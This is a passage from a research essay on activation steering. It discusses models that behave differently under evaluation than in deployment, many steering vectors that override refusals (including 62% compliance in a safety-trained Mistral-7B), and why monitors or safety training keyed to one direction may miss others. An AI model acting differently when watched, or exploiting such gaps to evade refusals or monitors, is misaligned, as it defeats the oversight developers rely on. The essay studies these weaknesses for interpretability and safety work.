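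Auditors can also test a steering vector on a model whose behaviour in deployment is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints to Python code in evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made it act during evaluations as it did in deployment, so in this case the vector revealed the right behaviour. But in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), prompts generally worked better than vectors. The model in that study produces a marker much more often when the prompt presents the task as an evaluation, and telling it that it wasn't in an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. A prompt also avoids the off-manifold objection, since text alone produces the resulting activations.

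An unsupervised search would need even stricter controls, because it selects vectors for their large effects. A fair comparison would generate as many control vectors as the search does and choose the best of them in the same way.

### Monitoring, safety training and claims about "the" direction

If many directions produce the same behaviour, an alarm on one of them may respond weakly to the others. The 240 vectors that overrode refusals in Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat had an average absolute cosine of 0.36, so moving the activations along one changes the score along another by only about a third as much. An alarm may work better at a later layer, where the effects of different vectors converge. The orthogonal code vectors produced similar activations at layer 16, and Cheng and colleagues found that different refusal vectors acted through mostly the same circuit. One later alarm might cover hundreds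 of earlier directions, though neither experiment tested this.

Removing a single direction has a similar limitation. If removing it stops a behaviour on the test prompts, the developer knows that the behaviour depended on that direction for those prompts, but other directions might still produce it in different circumstances.

Mack raises the same concern about safety training. Some methods train a model to treat a set of harmful requests differently from a set of harmless ones. A model may learn this most easily by relying on the one direction that best separates the two sets, which would leave other directions unprotected. Mack tested a version of Mistral-7B trained to scramble its own activations in response to harmful requests. The best unsupervised vector made the model comply 62% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a different steering method that the training's developers had tried.

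This shows that the training left a serious gap, but not that many directions caused it. One unprotected direction would be enough, and so would a pathway that no text activates. The result also depends on access to the model's activations, which people using it through a website don't have. Mack thinks such weaknesses may predict weaknesses to determined attacks through text. The perturbation view gives less reason to expect this, because text may never produce the same states.

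The many-directions view also affects how researchers should describe their results. If adding a vector makes a model refuse, the vector is sufficient for refusal under those conditions. If removing it stops refusals, the model needed that direction for the prompts tested. Neither result justifies calling it "the refusal direction". To make that claim more credible, researchers would need to search again from other starting points, and for vectors orthogonal to the first, with the same limit on the norm, and keep failing to find another that works. Sinii and colleagues' results give some support to a single-direction claim for mathematical reasoning, since their two orthogonal vectors did worse than the original, although both still had to come from the same kind of training.

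When a search finds many vectors, Mack suggests a way to test whether they are noisy copies of one direction. A researcher could replace a group of similar vectors in deep causal transcoding's formula with their average. If the formula then predicted later activations much less accurately, the differences between the vectors would be more than noise. The researcher could then check whether people can recognise those differences in the steered text. If they can, the vectors may represent finer concepts, such as different reasons for refusing, and each would need its own name. If they can't, one name could apply to all of them, but it would describe the behaviour rather than any one direction.
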